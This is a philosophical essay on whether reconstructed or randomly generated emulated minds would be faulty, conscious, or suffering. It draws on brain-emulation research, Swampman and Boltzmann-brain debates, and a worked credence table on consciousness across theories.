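Researchers have found that the brain map of a fruit fly larva is missing some synapses. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, use this example to argue that even rare errors may add up to a significant effect, depending on how they are distributed and how robustly the brain represents information. In a person, such errors could erase or distort memories, much as a head injury can. These two outcomes may affect the person very differently, since losing all memory of a holiday leaves a gap, while garbled memories could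 make someone grieve for a child who never existed.

Some systematic errors come from the software and would occur even with a perfect scan. A digital computer simulates a brain in small time steps. Linssen and Koene explain that steps that are too long can make neurons fire in sync when they should not. Shorter steps reduce the problem, but halving their length typically doubles the computation. Storing the strength of each synapse involves a similar tradeoff between precision and memory, and some models use only eight bits for each value, or even one. Longer steps and less precise values affect the whole network at once, so a project short of money might introduce the kind of error that redundancy does least to correct.

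### A preserved brain

The best evidence about a dead person would be their brain, if someone preserved it in time. Aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation chemically fixes brain tissue and then stores it at a very low temperature. According to Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, it preserves the connectome, the full map of connections between neurons, and should also keep proteins, fats and other large molecules in place. But it stops all brain activity and eliminates the differences in charge and chemical concentration across cell membranes.

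Surgeons sometimes cool patients until the brain's electrical activity stops, and the patients keep their long-term memories. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if they act during or shortly after training, but don't affect recall if they act six or more days later. Both findings suggest that a stable structure stores the memory, but it is less clear which one. When brain tissue is cooled, some of the tiny outgrowths through which neurons receive signals disappear, then return in the same places when the tissue warms up. A scan of the cold tissue would miss these outgrowths, although whatever determines where they grow back might still be there.

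Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists between August and October 2024, including 33 who had published on the physical basis of memory and 279 who had contributed to a computational neuroscience conference. About 71% of those who answered agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in neural connections and their strengths, rather than in molecular details. But only 46% agreed that a static, molecule-level snapshot of a whole brain would be enough to read out even one specific memory, and 32% disagreed.

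Survey respondents also estimated probabilities, assuming perfect preservation. The median estimate was a 41% chance that a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories. The median was 40% for the harder task of building an emulation that reproduced the original animal's long-term memory behaviour, using the preserved structure and recordings of brain activity from other members of its species. It rose to 62% if researchers also had recordings from the same animal's brain cells.

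The 41% figure is a degree of belief that some of a person's memories would survive, not an estimate of the share that would. Few respondents may have held that degree of belief, since the answers clustered around 10% and 75%. The memory specialists were more pessimistic than the conference group, with a median of 30% against 50%, but so few of them took part that the difference could be due to chance. Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the conference group responded to the invitation, so the respondents may not represent neuroscientists in general.

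The rise from 40% to 62% suggests that many respondents think structure alone omits something individual about how a brain's cells behave. Filling this gap with species averages would introduce a systematic error, because every cell in the correctly wired emulation would respond like an average cell of its type. This might leave memories intact while changing the person's mood or sensitivity to pain. The survey did not cover either, so even respondents who were confident about memory gave no opinion on whether the emulation would suffer.

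Actual preservation would also be worse than the survey assumed. In most deaths, blood stops flowing to the brain well before anyone can preserve it, and cells may die or lose synapses before then. A more accurate scanner would not remove this damage, because it is already in the tissue being scanned.

### A wiring map without molecular detail

Most existing brain maps come from electron microscopes, which show the shapes of neurons and where they connect but very little about their molecules. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al.) explains that these maps usually do not show the chemicals neurons use to signal, the receptors that detect them, or the channels that let charged particles through the cell membrane. These details affect how strong a connection is and how easily a neuron fires. Without recordings of the living brain, modellers must infer all this from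 the wiring, which leaves many values undetermined.

Most models also omit neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine that adjust the activity of whole circuits. This matters for suffering because the same wiring can support very different feelings. Morphine, for example, makes a wound hurt less without first rewiring the brain. An emulation with perfect wiring but the wrong chemistry might have all its memories and feel dreadful all the time, or feel no pain when it should.

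Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which need only produce the same outputs as the original, from an emulation, which must produce them through the same internal causes at some chosen level of detail. Schons argues that an emulation would need an accurate wiring diagram, some cells other than neurons, hormones and similar signals, accurate neural activity, and connections that change with experience. No existing model of any animal has all of these.

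The best-known attempt is a model of the fruit fly brain that a group at the University of California, Berkeley, published in 2024. Schons describes how the researchers took the wiring diagram of all 140,000 neurons, sent simulated sugar signals into the taste neurons, and let the activity spread. Each neuron's firing rate depended on its inputs, the strength of each connection, and whether the connection was excitatory or inhibitory. The resulting activity agreed reasonably well with recordings from real flies, and the model reproduced circuit activity involved in feeding and grooming. But the researchers kept most of the virtual brain silent so that it would not interfere with the feeding response, and the model did not fly, learn or socialise.

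This is encouraging evidence that a wiring map can preserve some inborn behaviour even without much molecular detail. We can learn little from it about individual memories, because practically every fly feeds and grooms itself. If half of a particular fly's memories were missing from the model, these tests would not reveal it.

In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company said the model covered more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses and produced several behaviours, and its video showed a virtual fly walking, looking for banana and grooming itself. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* rejected the popular claim that the company had uploaded an animal, and Carboncopies' *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation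 community* called for agreed definitions and tests of success. Without such tests, a convincing animation can make an emulation look far more faithful than it is.

The same problem arose a few months later, when researchers released a map of the male fly's brain and nerve cord with more than 166,000 neurons. Programmers quickly connected it to video games (Tom's Hardware, *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, examined the demonstrations whose code was available and found that most did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber had been overtrained on a single track, made little use of what it saw, and could not play other tracks. Some people online worried that programmers were torturing the virtual fly. Mineault replied that the virtual brains were not conscious,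 but the demonstrations did not test this.

Small nervous systems are also hard to reconstruct. The nematode worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have fully mapped the wiring of about ten individuals. Models of the worm reproduce some of its behaviours in a simulated body. But the best recordings capture only about half of its neurons for a few minutes at a time, partly because the worm twists so much. Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once. Researchers therefore cannot compare most of what a model of this nervous system does with the real one.

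In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China ran a model with as many neurons as a human brain on 14,000 graphics processors. Schons reports that it simulated about five minutes of brain activity at 1/120th of normal speed, which would have taken ten hours. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one member's brain. The scan was far too coarse to show individual cells, and the model's neurons had an average of only 600 synapses each. Nobody would expect the model to have that person's memories, but it shows that the hardware to run a badly reconstructed human brain may arrive long before the data needed to reconstruct one well.

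### DNA and a known upbringing

Turchin suggests taking a dead person's DNA and simulating their development under the conditions in which they grew up, with corrections based on what the person is known to have done. The DNA could come from marked graves, furniture and even soil. A human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, or about 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is less than one part in 100,000 of a 10¹⁵-bit mind file. The rest would have to come from simulated growth and experience.

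A person's DNA preserves the general plan of a human brain and some of their dispositions, but none of their memories. Even the dispositions are hard to read from DNA. Linssen and Koene describe studies of more than 200,000 people that found hundreds of places in the genome associated with intelligence test scores, each accounting for a tiny part of the differences between people. Knowing about the person's upbringing is of limited help, because nobody could know all of it. Even identical twins who grow up together, sharing nearly all their DNA and much of their upbringing, are two people with different memories.

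This method may produce an intact mind, though it is poor at recovering the person. A single error in the DNA can cause a serious disease, but many errors make no noticeable difference. As in Turchin's fourth patch, memories and skills that develop together should be consistent with each other, unless the AI edits the finished mind to match the records.

A reconstructed mind can therefore differ from the original person without being damaged, and a closer match may be more damaged than a looser one. *Resurrection through simulation*, an essay on recreating the dead by simulating history, argues that a partial match is better than none, "and the closer the better". That is plausible when both candidates are healthy. But suppose one has 99.9% of Alice's connections, and a fault in the remaining 0.1% keeps it in constant terror, while the other shares only her DNA and is content. The first is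 closer to Alice by almost any measure, but it is hard to see why anyone who cared about her would prefer to create it.

### Writings, recordings and other people's memories

Many people leave behind a lot of text, but it holds far less information than a brain. At about ten bits per word, 100 million words of diaries, messages and transcribed conversation would contain 10⁹ bits, a millionth of the mind file. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because a general model of the human mind could supply whatever people have in common, and many differences between brains probably have no effect on the mind. But even a detailed diary leaves out most of what happens each day.

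Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model, a program that learns to predict text, trained on somebody's diary. It could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly. But if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentioned, it would probably make up a plausible one, whereas a true emulation would recall the memory or report that it was no longer there. The diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so the program has to base its answer on what people tend to write.

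Turchin describes two ways of using such records without simulating a whole life. An AI could adjust a general model of a human mind until its behaviour matched the records, or it could predict the person's next post from the earlier ones without modelling a brain. Either might satisfy the person's friends, which Turchin calls "a very weak form of immortality" because people's expectations and memories of one another are weak and easily change.

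A program that only continues the records may write "my back is killing me" because such sentences often follow others like those in the letters. It may contain nothing that corresponds to the dead person's pain, and it may have no inner life at all. Adjusting a model of a mind to fit the records carries a different risk, because the records may fit a mind in constant pain as well as a happy one if the mind in pain never mentions its pain, as with Perry's Alice.

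The shallower imitation may therefore be safer for someone worried about suffering, provided that it really feels nothing, but it is no use to someone hoping to bring Alice back.

An imitation's measured accuracy depends on the questions it is asked. Suppose a program imitating someone correctly answers 90% of questions about opinions in the person's diary, but only 10% of questions about private memories that the diary omits. It would score 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, but friends who knew only the person's opinions would give it 90%. If the person has died, there may be nobody left who knows the right answers about the private memories. None of these scores would measure whether the program suffered.

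Linssen and Koene propose testing emulations more thoroughly, with a battery that covers the activity of the simulated neurons as well as memory, language, planning, movement and social skills. An emulation should match the original person rather than score well, so an emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. They also expect uploading to change people's personalities and goals because it changes their existence so radically, and suggest running the first tests straight afterwards so that these changes are less likely to be confused with faults in the emulation. They consider even a comprehensive battery necessary but not sufficient. Someone in constant pain might still sort cards correctly and recite the names of their schoolteachers. A low score would also be ambiguous, since it might reflect either a fault in the emulation or the shock of waking up as an emulation.

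### What people would owe to a faulty emulation

Researchers would probably emulate animals before humans. In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), the philosopher Anders Sandberg proposes judging the treatment of emulated animals by analogy with the real animals. MercatorNet explains that this means assuming an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treating it accordingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving out their pain systems.

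The analogy between an emulated mouse and a real one is most useful when the emulation is accurate. A faulty emulation might feel less than a real mouse does, but it could also feel more, for example if the scan missed the circuits that normally dampen pain. Treating it like a real mouse would then protect it too little. Virtual painkillers that work on a normal pain system may also fail on a broken one. Modellers could avoid this by leaving out the pain system, but only if they could identify all of it, and the emulation would then be less useful for studying how real mice behave.

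Sandberg warns that flawed early scans of humans could produce brain-damaged emulations that "we have a duty to take care of". Switching off such an emulation would be wrong if it would be wrong to let a biological person in the same condition die. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's worry that laboratories could end up with large numbers of emulated "patients" who need considerable resources, contribute nothing to improving the technology, and have no realistic chance of a cure.

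This would make the usual way of developing software very harmful. An engineer normally runs a draft, finds the faults, deletes it and tries again. If it took 1,000 drafts to emulate one healthy person, and every draft worked as a mind, the project would create 999 damaged minds along the way. Sandberg is unsure whether researchers could store a faulty emulation while they tried to make a better one. Storage would at least stop any suffering, and unlike death it is reversible. But if nobody ever found a cure, indefinite storage would be hard to distinguish from death, and a successful second attempt would not obviously help the first emulation.

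*Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* (Krzanowski and Krzanowski, 2023) argues that even a flawless emulation could become mentally ill. According to the paper, mental functions are functions of the brain, and human brains are prone to mental disorders. A whole brain emulation by definition reproduces all of the brain's functions, so it must also reproduce this tendency. The paper cites figures showing that 21% of American adults experienced mental illness in 2020, and 5.6% experienced serious mental illness. The conclusion follows if an emulation copies every function, but it concerns only a tendency, and an emulation of a healthy person would start out healthy.

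Krzanowski and Krzanowski mention construction flaws as a second source of disorder, but do not pursue the idea. These flaws could easily be the larger source in early emulations, since every emulation from the same laboratory might share one. Linssen and Koene suggest that cheap, low-fidelity emulations could predispose people to mental disorders, or even create disorders that do not occur in nature. Psychiatrists would have no experience treating these. An emulation might also seem healthy at first but deteriorate because it had run too long at too low a fidelity, and tests on the first day would miss this.

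Linssen and Koene imagine companies charging more for more accurate emulations, which would leave people who could not afford the best version with mental impairments. They propose legal minimum standards of fidelity and clear liability for companies whose emulations are defective or become damaged. They also suggest that an emulated person who was suffering could ask the operator to end the simulation and destroy the backups. But a damaged mind might be unable to ask, or might ask because of the damage, so the operator would have to decide whether a request expressed what the person wanted.

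Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reviews earlier warnings that researchers could create artificial suffering through engineering errors and fail to notice it. Chomanski sets this problem aside and asks whether it would be wrong to create an emulation that did not suffer needlessly but was completely at its operator's mercy. In one thought experiment, a genie offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with a good chance of a decent life. The genie will also implant a device that lets a man change the child's moods and personality, or kill the child, by pressing a button.

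Chomanski judges that Balthasar may accept if everyone in his world can be trusted to act justly, but not if people there enjoy hurting others. This focus on whether anyone will abuse the power is reasonable if the emulation's suffering is limited and known to its operator, as Chomanski assumes. But with a faulty emulation, Balthasar could want only the child's happiness and still leave the device on a setting that caused constant pain, if the child could not tell him and he had no other way to find out.

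## Deciding whether a randomly assembled mind has moral status

Sandberg's case for protecting emulated mice depends on their likeness to real mice. Even a faulty emulation is a copy of someone, but a mind made from random bits is not. It could still match a real person exactly by chance, and we would then have to decide whether its origin affects what it feels.

Suppose Alice is in severe pain, and a chance event produces a brain in exactly the same internal physical state. If phenomenal internalism is true, the second brain is in pain that feels exactly like Alice's. Pittard remarks in *Advancing the Boltzmann Brain Skeptical Challenge* that many people accept this view. If suffering is also enough for moral status, the second brain has moral status however it came about.

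Internalism is a claim about physical duplicates, and a computer is not a physical duplicate of a brain, so someone could accept internalism and still deny that any computer feels anything. But suppose two identical computers run identical files, one made by scanning Alice and the other by generating random bits that happened to match the scan. An internalist who thinks the first computer can suffer must accept that the second can too.

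A random generator will almost never produce an exact duplicate of anyone, so we need a claim about minds that are only similar. Saad mentions the claim that internal duplicates have somewhat similar experiences. If that claim also held for near-duplicates, it would be enough to cause concern, because a pain somewhat like Alice's would still be bad for whoever felt it.

### Swampman

In *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987), the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined standing in a swamp when lightning strikes a dead tree. The lightning reduces his body to its elements and, by coincidence, turns the tree into his physical replica. The replica, Swampman, leaves the swamp, seems to greet Davidson's friends in English, moves into his house and appears to write philosophy, and nobody can tell the two apart.

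Davidson still thought there was a difference. Swampman cannot recognise friends he has never met or remember a house he has never seen. He did not learn the word "house" in a context that would give it meaning, so the sound means nothing when he makes it. Davidson did not see how Swampman could have any thoughts. But he added in a footnote that an accidental or artificial object could come to think, and that Swampman "simply needs time" to acquire a causal history.

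Millikan (2014), in *On Swampkinds*, focuses on Swampman's lack of ancestors. In her 1984 version of the story, molecules come together by accident to form your exact double. She argued that the double would have no beliefs, hopes or fears because its evolutionary history would be wrong. On her view, an organ's function depends on what earlier organs of its kind did for the creatures that had them, and Swampman's organs have no such past. Millikan writes that if his brain would make good soup for cannibals, that is as much its function as thinking. Since nothing determines whether he is using his brain correctly, nothing he does with it can count as thinking truly or falsely, and she concludes that he does not think.

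Critics could object that this is a dispute about words, since we could call what Swampman does "thinking" or invent another term without changing anything about him. Millikan replies that the sciences depend on real groupings. We can learn about humans in general by studying a few, because humans inherit copies of the same genes and natural selection keeps removing harmful mutations. No such process connects Swampman to humans in general. He resembles one human, Davidson, because he has the same inner structure.

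This reply is more useful for psychology than for ethics. Millikan accepts that if Davidson has a salivation reflex, Swampman probably has one too. We can likewise ask whether Swampman would feel pain when Davidson would, but we can't answer that from a theory of biological kinds. Her view also has the odd implication that a mind made from random bits could not be damaged in its own right, because Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly except relative to somebody's interests. But if such a mind were in agony, being undamaged in this sense would not make it any better off.

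Davidson and Millikan discussed thought, but a creature without thoughts might still feel pain. Fred Dretske's theory also covers experience. According to Skokowski's *Review of Naturalizing the Mind*, Dretske held that all mental facts are facts about representation, and that facts about representation are facts about informational functions. A fuel gauge, for example, represents the amount of fuel because its function is to carry that information.

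In *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, Pautz applies this to seeing a tomato. Your brain is in a state that evolved to track things such as redness and roundness, and the state is available to the rest of your thinking. Swampman's matching brain state did not evolve to track anything, so on this view he has no experience of a tomato. A tracking theorist would presumably say something similar about pain, with bodily damage in place of the tomato.

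On such a theory, duplicates can also have different experiences. Pautz describes a planet with a yellow sky where strange light puts people looking up in the same brain state as people on Earth looking at a blue sky. Their brains evolved to use that state to track yellow, so they experience yellow. By the same reasoning, a brain state that is agony in a human might be something milder in a species that evolved to use it differently.

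The usual objection to these theories is that they are hard to believe, because they imply that two people could be exactly alike inside and yet only one of them have a headache. *Teleosemantics and Swampman* reports an informal survey in which such cases were the main reason the author's colleagues did not accept that mental content depends on a history of evolution and learning. Dretske himself conceded that internalism seems obvious, but he replied that such intuitions are unreliable. We might also have expected an exact duplicate of a fuel gauge to be a fuel gauge, and it need not be one. But the intuition about headaches persists, whereas most people give up the one about gauges after a moment's thought. Pautz favours internalism but thinks that arguments from intuition fail to establish it and that its defenders need empirical evidence.

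Another objection concerns new mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* discusses David Papineau's theory, on which a desire is for whatever effect led natural selection or learning to favour it. The first person ever to want to dance around a magnolia tree wearing two carrots for horns would have a desire that nothing had selected, so on the simplest version of the theory it would not be a desire for anything. Defenders can reply that new desires get their content from older parts, such as the concepts of dancing and carrots. A damaged mind might likewise be in a kind of distress that no human has ever felt. If the reply works, new distress made up of ordinary fear and pain would count as distress. Otherwise, a history-based theory would have trouble recognising it, however severe it seemed.

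### Saad's case for unconscious Boltzmann brains

Most philosophers see an unconscious Swampman as a problem for externalism. Saad considers it an advantage, because physicists could then accept theories that predict vast numbers of Boltzmann brains without concluding that most observers are deluded.

Saad's argument starts with a puzzle about a person who is looking at a blue triangle and a Boltzmann brain in empty space that is in exactly the same internal state. If the brain also experiences a blue triangle, some general principle should explain why. We would expect that principle to refer to a physical connection that the brain has with blue triangles but not with, for example, red squares. But the brain has never seen a triangle, and it belongs to no community whose members go into this state when they see one. It has no body to produce suitable behaviour, and what it would do with a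 body depends on which body we imagine. Someone who thinks the brain experiences something else has the same difficulty explaining why it has that experience.

Saad's solution is that the Boltzmann brain experiences nothing. This would follow from the simple tracking theory, which says that you have a sensory experience of a property if and only if you are in an internal state that plays a suitable role in your mind and tracks that property. A state tracks a property if the two would vary together under optimal conditions. Your brain state tracks blue triangles, but the Boltzmann brain's state tracks nothing, so on this theory the Boltzmann brain is unconscious.

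Pautz agrees that internalists have a problem here. It seems arbitrary that a pattern of firing neurons with no links to round things should produce an experience of roundness instead of some other shape. An internalist may have to accept a huge number of basic, unexplained laws, each linking a type of brain state to a type of experience. That makes internalism less attractive as a theory, but the lack of an explanation for a pain would not make it hurt less.

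The puzzle is also weaker for suffering than for sight. A blue triangle is outside the brain, so it makes sense to ask what connects the two. It is less clear that dread or nausea must be an experience of anything outside the brain. Someone could accept Saad's reasoning about triangles and still think that a Boltzmann brain might suffer.

Even if the tracking theory is true, it does not rule out all the minds that worry Saad. The physical theories in question also predict Boltzmann creatures, which have working bodies and come into existence by chance along with a patch of surroundings. If the patch extends only two metres in each direction, Saad thinks that the creature's brain still tracks nothing. In a larger patch, the creature can see and touch things in the ordinary way, and versions of the theory that define tracking by perception imply that it is conscious. If the theory instead defines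 tracking by evolution, the patch might have to cover the surface of a planet and include millions of years of the planet's past for the creature to be conscious.

On that version, many conscious creatures still have false beliefs about everything beyond their patch, including the astronomy that led physicists to predict such creatures. Saad therefore sketches a more radical theory, K-max interpretationism. An interpretation assigns experiences to physical systems throughout the universe. The best interpretation is the one with the best combination of simplicity and the amount of knowledge observers would have if it were true. On this theory, the experiences that actually occur are those the best interpretation assigns.

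If an interpretation gives experiences to every chance-made brain, then most observers are deluded. Saad argues that even the ordinary observers would know less than they think, much as you might not know that you are looking at a barn if it happened to be the only real one in a district full of fakes. This interpretation therefore scores badly on Saad's theory. An interpretation that restricts experience to creatures in very large regions with a long evolutionary past scores better, and the theory implies that it, or something like it, is correct.

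The theory makes every experience depend on the state of the whole universe. Saad replies that some physical laws also operate on the universe as a whole, and that we have no good reason to rule out the same for consciousness. The theory also needs to explain why the laws of consciousness happen to prevent mass delusion. Saad admits this, but answers that rival solutions, including several from physics, depend on similar coincidences. The theory also doesn't define "knowledge" or "simplicity" exactly.

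The theory also poses a problem for anyone concerned about suffering, because whether a creature is in pain would depend partly on how much everyone in the universe knows. Two creatures with identical injuries and nervous systems could differ in whether they felt anything, because counting one of them as conscious would add to the number of deluded observers. Saad offers the theory to protect physics from an awkward prediction. We would need much stronger support than that to justify ignoring a creature that appears to be in pain.

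### The three cases compared

Internalists treat the three cases alike, while externalists have to look at each one separately. For internalists, a mind suffers if its internal state realises suffering, whether the mind came from Alice's preserved brain, a random file or a fluctuation in empty space.

A reconstructed person has many causal ties to the original. If engineers copy Alice's preserved brain, the copy remembers her house because Alice once lived there and her brain recorded it. Her diary provides a similar but weaker link. Randomly generated parts have no such link, so an invented memory of a brother is of nobody. But the system that produces fear in the copy derives from one that evolved, and Millikan's emphasis on copying suggests that it could keep its function. If so, the copy can feel real fear of the invented brother.

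The general design of Turchin's template would come from knowledge of human brains, which evolved, but its settings would be random. The resulting mind might therefore satisfy a requirement for an evolutionary history but lack the kind of personal past Davidson required.

A mind from Almond's refilled file starts with neither an evolutionary history nor a history of learning. If it runs for a second in a sealed computer, most externalists would have reason to think it has no thoughts, and Dretske would have had reason to think it has no experiences. If its operators give it a camera and a body and leave it running for a year, it will learn to recognise the laboratory and the people in it. On Davidson's view, it will then be able to think about them. A strict evolutionary theory would still exclude it, because a lifetime of learning does not give it ancestors. Theories that also allow learning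 to create functions would eventually include it, although nobody has worked out how long this would take.

A Boltzmann brain usually falls apart long before it could form the ties to the world that externalism requires. Externalism is therefore most reassuring about these brains, which nobody can help, and least reassuring about reconstructed people and random minds that somebody keeps running.

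### Whether garbage could count too

The opposite worry is that even outputs that fail to work as minds may matter morally. Functionalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's states cause one another, whatever the system is made of. Many functionalists think that running the right computation would be enough to have a mind. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that this view makes minds far too common, because every ordinary physical system realises every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed number of states and rules for moving between them.

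Suppose a very simple machine goes through the states A, B, A, B. A rock is never in exactly the same physical condition twice, so we can number its conditions at four successive moments 1, 2, 3 and 4. If we define "A" as being in condition 1 or 3, and "B" as being in condition 2 or 4, the rock also goes through A, B, A, B. With a long enough list of conditions, the same method would match the rock's states to those of a simulation of Alice in pain.

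Putnam took this as a refutation of functionalism. Chalmers, in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), replied that the definitions cover only what the rock actually did. A calculator that shows 5 when you enter 2 + 3 would have shown 7 if you had entered 2 + 5, and this is part of what makes it a calculator. Nothing similar is true of the rock. Chalmers conceded that a fairly simple device with a clock and a dial could meet this condition for a machine that takes no input and whose states have no parts. He therefore also required each part of a computation's state to correspond to a separate part of the physical system, and those physical parts to affect one another in the right way. A brain simulation has billions of interacting parts, so a rock, or a computer running garbage, is extraordinarily unlikely to have parts that interact in the same pattern.

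In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik accepts Putnam's result and the conclusion that all kinds of physical systems have mental states to some degree. He argues that simple physical processes deserve a little moral weight. A hand pulling away from a hot stove is vastly more complex than two protons repelling each other, but Tomasik sees no obvious point between them at which a process becomes too simple to matter.

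If atoms have even slight sentience, their combined sentience could be significant because there are so many of them. Tomasik gives rough figures of 10⁸⁰ hydrogen atoms in the observable universe and 10¹⁰ humans. If each atom had 10⁻⁷⁰ times as much sentience as a person, all the atoms together would have about as much as all the people. Tomasik calls the idea speculative, and might in practice keep some concern for animal-like beings even if physics dominated the total.

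If Putnam's definitions were enough to make a mind, running Turchin's generator would make no moral difference, because the rock would already contain Alice in agony under one set of definitions and Alice in bliss under another. Tomasik's graded view avoids this result by giving much more weight to complex, animal-like processes. But on that view, a computer filling a file with garbage would presumably have about as much weight as the same computer doing someone's accounts, so the view gives no special reason to object to generating minds.

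Fragments are a more serious problem because a file that does not work as a mind might still contain a working copy of the circuits that process pain, with no memory, language or sense of self. It is hard to say where suffering would begin between those circuits and a whole person. Tomasik's argument from continuity is more persuasive for fragments than for atoms, because fragments share with us some of the machinery that we have reason to think matters.

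### Moral status without experience

In *Consciousness Ain't All That*, Levy (2024) questions whether moral status depends on experience. Levy distinguishes phenomenal consciousness, what an experience feels like, from access consciousness, the availability of information throughout a mind. A machine could in principle have access consciousness without phenomenal consciousness.

Philosophers who think feeling is essential often appeal to a thought experiment by Charles Siewert. In Uriah Kriegel's version, God offers to ensure you achieve everything you want, on the condition that you never feel anything again. Kriegel thinks such a life would have no value for him, and that he might as well be destroyed and replaced by a duplicate. Levy suggests this reaction may be a product of our time. The Greeks of Homer's era often prized glory above life, and might have accepted the offer for their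 own sake.

Levy's main objection is that phenomenal consciousness does not explain why some beings matter more than others. If having any experience at all gave a being full protection against sacrifice for the benefit of others, it would be wrong to trap a few mice to protect the grain that many people need, since mice almost certainly have experiences. Suppose instead that protection increases with the richness of experience. The mantis shrimp has between 12 and 16 kinds of light-sensitive cell, compared with three for colour in humans, and for all we know its visual experience is richer than ours. Levy concludes that functional properties, such as the ability to think in complex ways and plan, probably explain much of why some beings matter more. Phenomenal consciousness may be sufficient but not necessary for moral value.

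The comparison with mice gives a reason to think that complex thought increases the moral importance of a being that feels, but it does not show that complex thought would matter in a being that felt nothing. Levy does argue separately that the features that supposedly make feeling special, such as its privacy, belong equally to access consciousness. Your unspoken thoughts about giraffes, for example, are as private as your experience of red.

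If Levy is right, a randomly generated mind that made plans but felt nothing could have moral status, and deleting it might wrong it. We would then have to consider more minds, but they wouldn't add much to the suffering Turchin fears. Levy agrees that pain is bad at least largely because of how it feels, so a mind without feelings could have its plans frustrated but would not be in pain.

### Acting without knowing which theory is true

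Someone will probably have to decide whether to run a generator before these disputes are settled. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) consider a similar decision about Emma, an imaginary emulation that a company bases on thousands of brain scans and then trains to be safe and useful. At first, many of Emma's settings are averages across those brains, and her processing is so incoherent that it would be a stretch to credit her with beliefs or desires. It is also unclear whether she can be conscious at this stage. After the equivalent of several million years of biological processing, she resembles a person who is dreaming or psychotic, and plausibly has emotions and a fragmented stream of experience. She begins to think clearly only much later.

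Bradley and Saad suggest that, on current evidence, it would be reasonable to assign at least a 50% probability to Emma being conscious and having moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable to assign less than 1% to the stronger claim that her interests matter at least as much as an ordinary human's. These judgements concern an emulation that ends up with human abilities, so they do not apply directly to a badly damaged mind or to Emma in her early, incoherent stages.

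Bradley and Saad do not think we need to be sure of a being's moral status before taking its interests into account. For example, it would be wrong to put people into comas in which they would probably be conscious and suffering, even if they turned out to be unconscious. Philosophers disagree about how low a probability we may ignore. Bradley and Saad mention a possible cut-off of 1%, a proposal by Jeff Sebo and Robert Long to consider any AI system with at least a one in 1,000 chance of consciousness, and the view that any chance above zero deserves some weight.

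We can estimate the probability that a particular mind is conscious by multiplying our credence in each theory of consciousness (how likely we think it is to be true) by the chance that the mind is conscious if that theory is true, then adding up the results. We invented the credences below for illustration and defined the theories so that only one can be true. We also assume that all three minds work as minds.

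| Theory | Credence | Reconstructed person in a computer | Mind from a random file, just started | Boltzmann brain of ordinary brain tissue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right internal organisation is enough | 40% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Only brain tissue can feel | 30% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Experience needs the right history or surroundings | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Some other theory | 10% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
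| **Probability of experience** | | **61%** | **45%** | **75%** |

The random file gets 40% from the first theory and 5% from the last, for a total of 45%. The Boltzmann brain has a higher total than the reconstructed person, even though it has no past, because it is made of the right material for the second theory. Anyone who suspects that computers cannot feel should therefore be relatively more concerned about accidental brains.

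A mind without experiences could still have moral status if planning and reasoning are enough for it. Suppose we give this view a 20% chance of being right, and assume that all three minds can plan and reason and that any mind with experiences has moral status. The random-file mind has a 45% chance of having experiences. Adding 20% of the remaining 55% brings its chance of moral status to 56%. The same calculation gives 69% for the reconstructed person and 80% for the Boltzmann brain.

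These totals depend heavily on the credences. If we move 30 percentage points from the first theory to the third, the random-file mind's chance of having experiences falls from 45% to 15%, which is still far above any of the proposed cut-offs. To get it below one in 1,000, we would have to be nearly certain that every theory on which such a mind could feel is false, and the arguments for externalism are far too weak to justify that.

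Keeping the mind running can raise the chance that it has experiences. If a year with a camera and a body raised that chance from zero to 50% under the third theory, the overall chance would rise from 45% to 55% with the original credences.

For an unexamined output, we also have to multiply the chance that a working mind has moral status by the chance that the output works as a mind. If one in ten outputs from a template works, an unexamined output has about a 5.6% chance of having moral status as a working mind. A file of raw random bits has almost no such chance, and would fall below even the most cautious cut-off above zero, unless fragments or simple physical processes also count.

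## Judging whether such minds would mostly suffer

Turchin writes that the large number of damaged copies "implies suffering" for the person copied, but gives no argument for this. Even if damage causes some pain, it need not make a life bad on balance, just as a toothache need not ruin an otherwise lovely holiday. Turchin needs the stronger claim that damage makes life bad on balance for most damaged minds.

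### Why damage might hurt

The simplest reason to expect suffering is that a damaged mind may find its situation frightening. It might wake in a place it doesn't recognise, unable to make anyone understand it, with vivid and alarming memories of things that never happened. Turchin also expects most random minds to suffer, or to make other people suffer, because they would not be human or adapted to our world.

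These reasons assume that the mind notices something is wrong and cares about it. A false memory that fits everything else a person believes does not hurt merely because it is false. A mind that can't compare its memories with its surroundings may not be puzzled by them. A fish on a beach suffers, if fish can suffer, because its body needs water and its nervous system registers the lack. A random mind in a computer needs only electricity, so a strange environment doesn't deprive it of anything it wants unless the mind has something like hunger or breathlessness.

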